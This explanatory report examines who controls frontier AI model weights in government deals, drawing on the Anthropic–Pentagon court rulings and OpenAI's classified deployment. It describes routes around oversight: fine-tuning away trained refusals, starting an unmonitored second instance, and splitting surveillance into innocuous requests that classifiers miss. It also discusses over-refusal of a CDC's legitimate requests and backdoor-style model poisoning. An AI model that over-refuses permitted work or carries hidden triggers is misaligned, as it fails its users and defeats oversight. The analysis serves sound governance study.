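# Who holds the weights when governments buy frontier AI models

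## What it means to hold a model's weights

Governments now buy frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, from the companies that train them. One buyer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has been called the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to its May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In that release, the Pentagon also announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies train models, and others mostly supply chips or data centers. The Pentagon named the companies and the networks but did not disclose who would store each model or who could switch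 one on.

Those details matter because a trained model is a file. Depending on the deal, the file may stay in the cloud of the vendor (the company that trained the model), move to a contractor's platform, or sit on the agency's own machines. Its location determines who could in practice run a copy outside the rules the buyer and seller agreed on.

### The file and the running copy

A model starts as a mathematical structure, its architecture, containing adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs an enormous amount of text through the structure and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The weights are the numbers left at the end of training.

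To use the model, someone loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, and starts a program that answers requests. Each running copy is called an instance. One file can supply a single instance or ten thousand, and shutting an instance down doesn't change the file.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains why the weights file deserves special protection. Training takes data, algorithms and computing power on a huge scale, and RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it without restrictions or monitoring. RAND puts the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece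 of one). It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from the file itself.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a model's weights form a single digital object, whereas know-how is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads. Know-how is therefore much harder to locate, while the question of who has a given model has a fairly definite answer, at least in principle.

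### Illustration: a trillion-parameter model

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each one takes up a byte of storage.

- The file is 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte.
- That is 8 × 10¹² bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second moves it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, if the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else.
- A server with eight accelerators of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The weights fit, with about 500 gigabytes left over for the working memory that every conversation takes up.

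Vendors of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so these figures indicate scale and don't estimate the size of any particular product. They match measurements of models whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters at one byte each. According to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide for engineers who run the model, long inputs require sixteen H800 accelerators, which have less memory than the chips in the illustration, so the file size alone understates the hardware needed. Storage and memory needs also depend on the precision of the weights. A later version, Kimi K2.6, takes about 2 terabytes on disk at two bytes per parameter, while a compressed edition needs about 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

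Newer models are bigger, but servers also hold more. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured its weight files at 1,561 gigabytes. The same link would carry them in about 21 minutes. The chipmaker AMD calculates that one of its current-generation machines, with eight accelerators, holds the whole model with memory left over.

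RAND treats the weights' size as a help to the defender, since terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice or block than a short document. Size does help when someone independent watches the network link, but much less when the person making the copy also runs the network or has permission to move the file for an ordinary reason such as a backup.

### Which gates travel with a copy

A gate is any check that a request must pass before the model acts on it. Vendors use several at once. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between the vendor Anthropic and the Pentagon, lists three for the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes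 intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model. Some deployments add human approval, where a person must confirm an action before the software carries it out.

Of these, only the training is in the weights. When a vendor trains a model to refuse certain requests, that behavior is encoded in the weights. A copy of the file on a machine with no network connection therefore keeps the behavior, and no one has to install or maintain it.

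Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, though. Customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on their own data to suit their work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model, so defenders can only hope to make removing them laborious. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behavior in models that had been relatively safe. An agency that adapts a model for a legitimate task could therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

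Some evidence suggests, however, that developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to add later by leaving it out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a result in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as safeguards added after the main training did. OpenAI also reported that deliberately misaligned fine-tuning did not bring its downloadable gpt-oss models up to its high-risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But filtering works by keeping knowledge out of the model, and Casper and colleagues find that it holds up for whole fields of science but does little for simpler tendencies, such as refusing requests. A government that wanted a model to sift its citizens' messages would need only ordinary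 reading ability, which developers cannot filter out of a useful model.

Most of this research concerns models that anyone can download. An agency that holds a closed model's weights on its own unrestricted hardware is in the same technical position as a downloader. But the agency has a contract, a legal department and a reputation, and an anonymous downloader may have none of these.

The safety stack, meaning the classifiers, monitors and filters that run around a model while it is in use, is separate software from the weights. A company that deploys a model with closed weights can add content filters and fully control the points of access, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that once other people hold the weights, they can trivially disable external safeguards. Someone who copies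 only the weights has no external safeguards to disable, and would have to build any they wanted.

Human approval is also enforced by software that sits between the model's output and the outside world. If someone runs the same weights without that software, the model can produce the same proposed action, and nothing will hold it until a person agrees. A usage policy binds whoever signed it but has no technical effect. The judge in the Anthropic case called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technological means to enforce.

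An ungated copy is one that someone can run without the gates that apply to the official deployment. Copies can be ungated to different degrees. A bare weights file keeps its trained refusals until somebody trains them away. A vendor can also tailor a model to a government customer from the start, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its version for national security users.

### Five powers over a copy

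Custody of a copy of a model consists of five practical powers, and different parties can hold different ones.

| Power | What the holder can do | What the holder may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Keep the file and duplicate it | A usable model, if the file is encrypted and the key is elsewhere |
| Decrypt | Turn the encrypted file back into usable numbers | The file itself, or hardware to run it on |
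| Start | Launch instances and choose what safety stack runs around them | A copy to take away, if the machine is set up to load weights without exposing them |
| Alter | Train the model further, or replace it with another version | The file, if the vendor sells further training as a service |
| Read logs | See what users asked and what the instances did | Any ability to run the model |

Storing and decrypting are dangerous together, because a party that can do both, and has a suitable server, can start and alter its own copy without keeping logs. A customer can also alter a model without having the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes in its ladder of access levels services where customers fine-tune a model that stays on the vendor's machines, and Casper and colleagues note that several experiments on weakening safeguards used such services. A customer can therefore weaken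 a safeguard trained into the model, although the vendor at least has the chance to watch. Reading logs gives a party no control over the model, but a party without any logs has little chance of noticing that someone else has misused an instance. Even complete logs from the official deployment would not cover a copy running elsewhere.

Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers customers models from other companies and shows how the powers over a model can be divided among different parties in an ordinary commercial product. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, after a vendor delivers a model, Amazon copies the vendor's software into accounts that Amazon's staff own and operate, and the vendor has no access to those accounts, their logs or customers' requests. AWS's guidance recommends logging requests and answers, but the customer has to turn this on. However,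 one setting, which AWS's *Data retention* documentation lists as a requirement for certain models, lets Amazon keep customers' data and share it with the company that made the model. A vendor's access to customers' data can therefore depend on how an account is configured, and a buyer who reads only the general description could get this wrong.

Government agencies and cloud companies divide the work in a similar way. In the Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025), the cloud company is responsible for the physical security of the servers, and the agency office that runs the application is responsible for its data, including switching on encryption and logging. The agency's other duties depend on what it rents. An agency that rents bare virtual machines must secure everything it installs, from the operating system up, while one that rents a finished software service has the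 fewest duties. Responsibility for encryption keys varies so much between options that the department advises offices to study it separately. If an agency puts weights on bare virtual machines and manages the keys itself, it has most of the five powers, even though someone else owns the building.

### Where the weights sit, and who might misuse them

Three arrangements cover most purchases. In the first, the government sends requests to a model whose weights stay on machines the vendor controls, so the vendor can keep its whole safety stack running and can cut off access. In the second, an intermediary, either a cloud provider or a defense contractor, runs the vendor's model for the government, and the vendor may see none of the requests, as on Bedrock. In the third, the weights sit on the agency's own hardware, as at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. That hardware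 may be air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to outside systems. Real contracts can mix these arrangements. For example, a vendor might keep operating its safety stack inside another company's data center, or an agency might house a machine that it cannot open.

Much of this happens in clouds that the US government grades by the secrecy of the information they may handle. Classified information has three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. For clouds, the Pentagon uses a separate scale of Impact Levels: Level 2 is for non-sensitive information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. A commercial cloud company that wants Level 6 work must build a classified cloud region, a set of data centers for secret government work that is cut off from the public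 internet. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* page, the rules call for dedicated infrastructure in approved facilities, connected only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. Microsoft staffs its own region with US citizens who hold clearances. Systems above Secret, including Top Secret ones, go by "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term". Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a government-wide program that vets commercial clouds for unclassified work. All of these grades are about protecting the government's information. A high grade means that outsiders, and usually most of the vendor's employees, have no access, but it does not determine whether the cloud company or the agency can quietly start a second instance.

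Three kinds of actor could want a copy of the model that runs outside the agreed controls. The government may decide, as an institution, that the vendor's gates get in its way. The vendor may run a copy for purposes that its customer or the public never agreed to, and it can do so after any sale because it keeps the original under all three arrangements. The third is a faction, a group inside the government, the vendor or the intermediary that acts without the institution's authority. Contracts bind institutions, so they constrain a faction only through the controls the institution puts on its own people. A faction's chances depend on how many people it needs to store and decrypt the weights and start the model, and on whether anyone outside the group can read the logs.

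There is little public evidence of how often model weights are stolen or secretly copied. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Neither count would include a copy that an authorized administrator made and kept secret.

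Four questions cover most of what matters in a purchase: who stores the weights, who can start or alter a running copy, who sees the logs, and what happens when the contract ends. If the vendor hosts the model, it can end access by closing the customer's account. If the customer or an intermediary has the file, someone has to delete it, and deleting one copy leaves any others made in the meantime.

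## Claude on a contractor's platform: what two courts found about control after delivery

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the version for national security users, since March 2025 and gets it through other companies' platforms. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the model may do, and Anthropic sued in two courts. Both courts had to consider how much control a vendor keeps over a model after delivery, so the cases produced an unusually detailed public record of who held which powers. Much of that record is in an August 27, 2026, ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

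### From Anthropic to the contractor's platform

Lin found that Anthropic's part in putting a model on the Pentagon's systems ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a primary defense contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it. Lin describes these companies by role, but one company named in the litigation is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), an account of the second ruling, mentions press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about a military operation. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services had jointly announced that defense and intelligence agencies would get Claude inside Palantir's platform, on Amazon's cloud.

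That was four months before the Pentagon started using Claude Gov. Claude Gov was probably delivered the same way, with the weights in Amazon's data centers and military users reaching them through Palantir's software. This is an inference, though, and it doesn't establish whose accounts hold the weights.

The model may run on Bedrock, in accounts that Amazon's staff operate and the vendor cannot enter. A contractor that builds on Bedrock sends requests to the model and never handles the weights. But a contractor can also rent bare machines from Amazon and load the weights itself, which gives its engineers access to the file. Lin's findings fit both arrangements. The difference hardly matters to Anthropic, which has no access in either case, but it determines whether the people who could make a stray copy work for Amazon, Palantir or both.

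The findings divide the five powers of custody roughly as follows.

| Power | Anthropic, after delivery | The Pentagon, its contractors and their cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Keeps its own original but cannot reach the delivered copy | Hold the delivered copy, in accounts that the findings do not identify |
| Decrypt | Cannot open the delivered copy | At least one of them must be able to, or the model would not run |
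| Start | Has no way to start or stop instances there | Start instances, first for testing and then for use |
| Alter | Can only train a replacement | Decide when a replacement goes in; the findings do not cover further training of the copy they have |
| Read logs | Sees neither prompts nor risk scores | Whoever runs the platform can presumably read both |

### What Anthropic can and cannot do to a delivered copy

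The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic kept far more power than this. In a memorandum dated March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He added that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

Lin found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and that a deployed model does not degrade or change on its own. The weights stay the same because an instance reads them to compute an answer and writes nothing back. What a user types stays in working memory or in any records the platform keeps. The same weights can still give different answers to the same question, and an unfamiliar kind of request may produce a response that nobody saw in testing.

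Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like an operating system. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. Before a new model goes into use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and run their own evaluations. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and with what people would answer. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to feedback and requests.

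Claude Gov has fewer safeguards than the commercial product. It keeps some of the protective training, but a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt replaces the safeguards that can intervene during use. The monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's answer, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Lin did not say who reads the scores, and the monitor offers no protection unless someone at the Pentagon or the contractor does.

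Anthropic's remaining control is its usage policy, which the companies running the Pentagon's platforms agreed to. The version they agreed to was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy is purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it would have to learn of a breach from someone else.

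The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, which the press reports linked to Palantir, shows how little a vendor in this position can do. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Lin noted that Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

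### How much rests on one declaration

Most of these findings come from a single written declaration to the court by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Lin cites it for nearly everything about custody, including Anthropic's lack of access to deployed copies, prompts and risk scores, the testing of replacement models, and the absence of any technical enforcement of the usage policy.

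A second declaration, from Anthropic's chief science officer, covers how language models behave and why the company wanted to keep its two restrictions.

Ramasamy works for the company that brought the lawsuit. Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which settles a dispute without a trial when neither side genuinely contests the important facts. The procedure doesn't involve inspecting servers or cross-examining witnesses before a jury, so "undisputed" in her ruling means that the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

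The Pentagon and its contractors operate the systems, so the government was well placed to find a hidden connection back to Anthropic, which would have saved its case. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he filed another declaration, in which he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updated models. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their own argument. Michael also mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

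The declaration is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has no remote access. Anthropic took the same position in the other court, where it told the judges in April that it had no visibility, no technical ability and no "kill switch" after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The declaration provides much less evidence about what the contractor or the cloud provider can do, because Ramasamy was answering an accusation against Anthropic and had no reason to list the administrators at other companies who can open the file.

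### The refusals at the CDC

The government's best example of a vendor's restrictions hindering an agency involved a different product, the ordinary commercial Claude. In 2025 the model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which studies dangerous diseases and so has good reason to ask questions that a commercial model might reasonably refuse. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's purposes. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

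The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the CDC, and the appeals court in Washington took the general point seriously. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The CDC's problem is a fair reason to worry about refusals, but it is little evidence about remote control. Since Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene, a refusal there would have to come from the model's training, which was complete before the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested the model. The two products also differ in how an agency gets a refusal fixed. Anthropic could help with the CDC's problem while the agency was using the model. On a Claude Gov platform, Anthropic would need to supply a new model, unless the operators worked around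 the refusal themselves, for instance by rewording the request or training the copy further.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic until late 2025. Its security agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

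Anthropic's reasons, as Lin summarizes them, were partly technical. The company did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also thought existing law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" in a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

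Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

The Pentagon fought hard over restrictions that Anthropic could neither enforce nor monitor, possibly because a contract term can matter a great deal to an institution with lawyers even when software doesn't enforce it. The contractors had agreed to the policy, and a contractor that knowingly let the military break it would be taking a legal risk. Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in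 real time for an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions other than the usage policies. Even if the Pentagon had promised to call first, the model would have worked without the call.

### Two statutes, two answers

Hegseth used two separate laws against Anthropic, and each led to a different court. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, grew out of concern in 2010 that global supply chains had exposed military systems to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic (2026) stressed to that court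 that the two laws were different authorities.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Similar acts, and also conduct that may "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
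| Ruling | Lin struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | The panel upheld it 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and not a company's open insistence on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. An email from Michael also counted against the government. He told Anthropic on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated it a threat, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

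The section 3252 designation was narrower than Hegseth's public order suggested. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation concerned Claude as a component of a national security system and would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for one.

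Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They based their ruling on the wording of the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny reports that they read "manipulate" to include openly building limits into a product, even without a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

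The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the vendor's control comes from supplying future models. In Bot Mutiny's account, the majority did not find that Anthropic could reach a model already in use, so the two rulings do not conflict on that fact. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

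Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and she thought those neighboring terms narrowed its meaning to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, the vendor that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

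Henderson seems to have the stronger argument about the word "manipulates." Under the majority's reading, a vendor "manipulates" a model if it trains the model to refuse anything, and every major vendor does that. This is a problem for custody because trained refusals are the only technical control that stays with the weights when they are transferred, and the majority's reading means a vendor can become a security risk by adding them.

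The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case, so it has stayed in force throughout (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Separately, the government had appealed an earlier, temporary order by Lin to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

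### Does control over the next version reach the delivered copy?

Suppose the Pentagon is running one version of Claude Gov in June, and Anthropic learns of a use it objects to. Anthropic can do nothing to that version, but it can train the next one, due in September, to refuse such requests. The Pentagon's evaluators then test the new model on the tasks the Pentagon cares about, see it refuse, and reject it, so the Pentagon keeps using the June version as before.

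Anthropic would still have achieved something, because the Pentagon would be stuck with an aging model while other countries and companies moved on to newer ones. This part of the majority's "amber" argument is serious, since a military that has built its work around one supplier's models depends on that supplier for the next one. But this leverage works slowly, so the buyer can see it coming and switch vendors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted another supplier. The government did not dispute that the Pentagon controls when a new Anthropic model goes into use.

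The majority also worried about a more dramatic danger. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. A delivered model could refuse a request at a bad moment, but the refusal would come from training that finished before delivery. Anthropic could not choose when the model refused or even know that it had. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing the model on realistic tasks and keeping another system ready. It would face the same risk with any vendor that trains its models to refuse some requests.

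The risk of hidden behavior is harder to dismiss. If a vendor trained a model to write subtly faulty code whenever a request mentioned a particular ship, evaluators who never mentioned the ship would find nothing wrong and approve the model. The vendor would then have power over a copy it could no longer access, because it had trained the behavior into the weights before delivery. By the time of the summary judgment, this possibility, called model "poisoning", was the government's main argument.

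Lin rejected it for lack of evidence. The government had not shown that existing tests would miss such sabotage, and had no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning it. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Her conclusion about Anthropic seems right, but it doesn't show that testing is reliable in general, since a test can only reveal behavior that the testers manage to trigger. Still, a vendor that wanted to poison a model would have to guess the trigger months ahead, could not see the prompts to learn whether the trigger had come up, and could not call off the sabotage if circumstances changed.

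So Anthropic influences a delivered copy through the training it did before delivery, and it influences the Pentagon through the models it may supply next. Neither gives it custody of the copy or lets it prevent or detect someone starting a second instance. Threatening to withhold new models might deter the Pentagon as an institution, because it wants those models, but would hardly worry a few people who already had a copy that met their needs.

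Each new Claude is a separate file, so every update also leaves the previous version in place until somebody deletes it. The old version can still run, and it may have weaker refusals than the new one. Neither side had reason to raise this problem with replacement.

### Who could run an ungated copy

The Pentagon as an institution has few safeguards left to remove from the official deployment: trained refusals, a monitor that cannot intervene, and a contract. If officials wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, they could type the requests into the official system, and Anthropic would not see them. Claude might refuse some requests, but the officials could ask the contractor to train the copy further to get past the refusals, or do it themselves if they hold the weights. A separate copy would mainly help them hide the work from the Pentagon's own auditors, inspectors and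 lawyers.

A faction is therefore more likely to want a secret copy, and it would need help from inside the contractor and the cloud provider. An administrator at whichever company operates the model may not need to take the file anywhere. The platform already has the weights, the accelerators and the software that loads one onto the other, so the easiest route is to start a second instance in the same environment and either leave out the monitor or send its records elsewhere. The file's size offers no protection against this, because the file never leaves the building.

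Whether one administrator could do this alone depends on details that did not need to come out in the lawsuits. If the company splits the decryption key among several employees, or requires a second person to approve each new instance, the faction has to recruit more people. If the operator is Amazon and Palantir only sends requests, a Palantir engineer can misuse the official model but cannot copy it. Testing gives somewhat more people the opportunity, since cloud providers and the Pentagon must both run a new model before it goes into use, and the official deployment's logging may not cover those test instances.

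Anthropic could also run its own copy, because it trained Claude Gov and keeps the original. The Pentagon's testing covers only what Anthropic delivers, not what Anthropic does with the same weights on its own machines. If an employee of a contractor or cloud provider started an extra instance, Anthropic would have no prompt, risk score or connection to the machine that it could use to find out. The Pentagon might find out if it receives the operator's records of every instance and someone checks them against the list of approved ones. The audit that Michael described was a search for intrusions into Anthropic's technology. Finding an extra copy would take a different search, using records that the operator's own administrators may well control.

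## OpenAI's classified cloud deployment: a vendor that keeps running the safeguards

On February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov after delivery, but OpenAI says it will keep running the safeguards around its model while the military uses it, which would give it some view of the deployment and perhaps a way to intervene. The fullest public description of the deal is *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post OpenAI published on February 28 to defend the contract. Much of the post is in the future tense, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of how the system works in use.

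### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI names three uses it will not support: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The model runs only in a cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. This limit applies only to this agreement, since OpenAI also has a model on Los Alamos National Laboratory's own hardware. OpenAI runs the safety stack, keeps "full discretion" over it, and will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can terminate the contract.

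Most of these protections need help from whoever operates the classified cloud region.

| Element | What OpenAI could see or stop | What it needs from the region's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | Keeps the weights off drones and field computers, but shows OpenAI nothing about use | A promise not to copy the file elsewhere |
| Safety training | The model refuses some requests, and OpenAI learns nothing when it does | Nothing, unless someone trains the refusals away |
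| Classifiers | Flag, and perhaps block, the requests that pass through them | A setup that sends every request through them, and installation of updates |
| Cleared staff | Whatever their accounts let them read | Accounts, access to logs, and freedom to follow up |
| Termination | Ends the Pentagon's right to use the model | Someone to shut down the instances and delete the weights |

OpenAI argues that the cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but weaker for one with a working link, which could take instructions from a data center. The rule also doesn't prevent a model in the cloud from picking targets for people to approve in a hurry.

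### Running classifiers behind an air gap

A classifier in a safety stack is usually a smaller model that scores text. It scores a user's request before the main model receives it, and a second classifier may score the answer before the user sees it. If a score passes a threshold, the software can block the exchange or store it for a person to review. On an ordinary commercial service, the vendor's staff can monitor the scores from their own offices and change a threshold the same day.

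A classified region has no connection to OpenAI's offices, so the classifiers have to run inside it, on the operator's machines. OpenAI's uncleared employees cannot read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI could train a new version of a classifier outside and have someone carry it in through the region's approval process, but the training examples would have to come from unclassified material, and the requests that matter most are secret. OpenAI's cleared researchers could instead write examples inside the region, if the operator gives them the computing power.

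The number of cleared reviewers also limits how many alarms can be checked. Suppose military users send a million requests a day and the classifiers wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand. Reviewing those 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people with clearances. OpenAI has not published the size of its cleared team. A smaller team would have to sample the alarms or raise the threshold for flagging a request, and either choice would let more misuse through.

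Surveillance is especially hard for a classifier to detect. Suppose an office feeds ten million private messages to the model, one at a time, and asks for the topic and tone of each. A classifier that scores each request separately has only a short message and a harmless question to go on. Recognizing the surveillance requires looking at the requests together and knowing that Americans wrote the messages. So OpenAI's staff would need logs that cover many requests from the same account, and some information about where the data came from, which may be in a government database they have no permission to open.

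OpenAI says that running and updating the classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The classifiers might only flag violations, but if they can also block requests, OpenAI has roughly the power that Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of having. The Pentagon reached its deal with OpenAI, which says it can update live safeguards, three days before Michael's memorandum. The Pentagon may have insisted on approving each update, or on classifiers that only flag. If it did neither, its objection to Anthropic had less to do with technical control than Michael suggested.

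Even a complete set of classifiers checks only the requests that go through it. As on Claude's platform, administrators who can decrypt the weights could start a second instance without the safeguards, and OpenAI's staff would see nothing unusual on the official system. A stronger design would keep the weights encrypted until the hardware confirms that the program requesting the key is the approved one, classifiers included. OpenAI's post does not mention such a design.

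### Who operates the region

OpenAI's post doesn't name the cloud provider, and there are two obvious candidates.

The evidence for Amazon is more direct. *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026) reported on March 17 that OpenAI had signed a contract to sell AI to defense and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. The contract lets OpenAI support the Pentagon under the February deal. OpenAI had earlier changed its agreement with Microsoft so it could use rival clouds for national security customers. The report gives no terms on who stores the weights or who can start the model.

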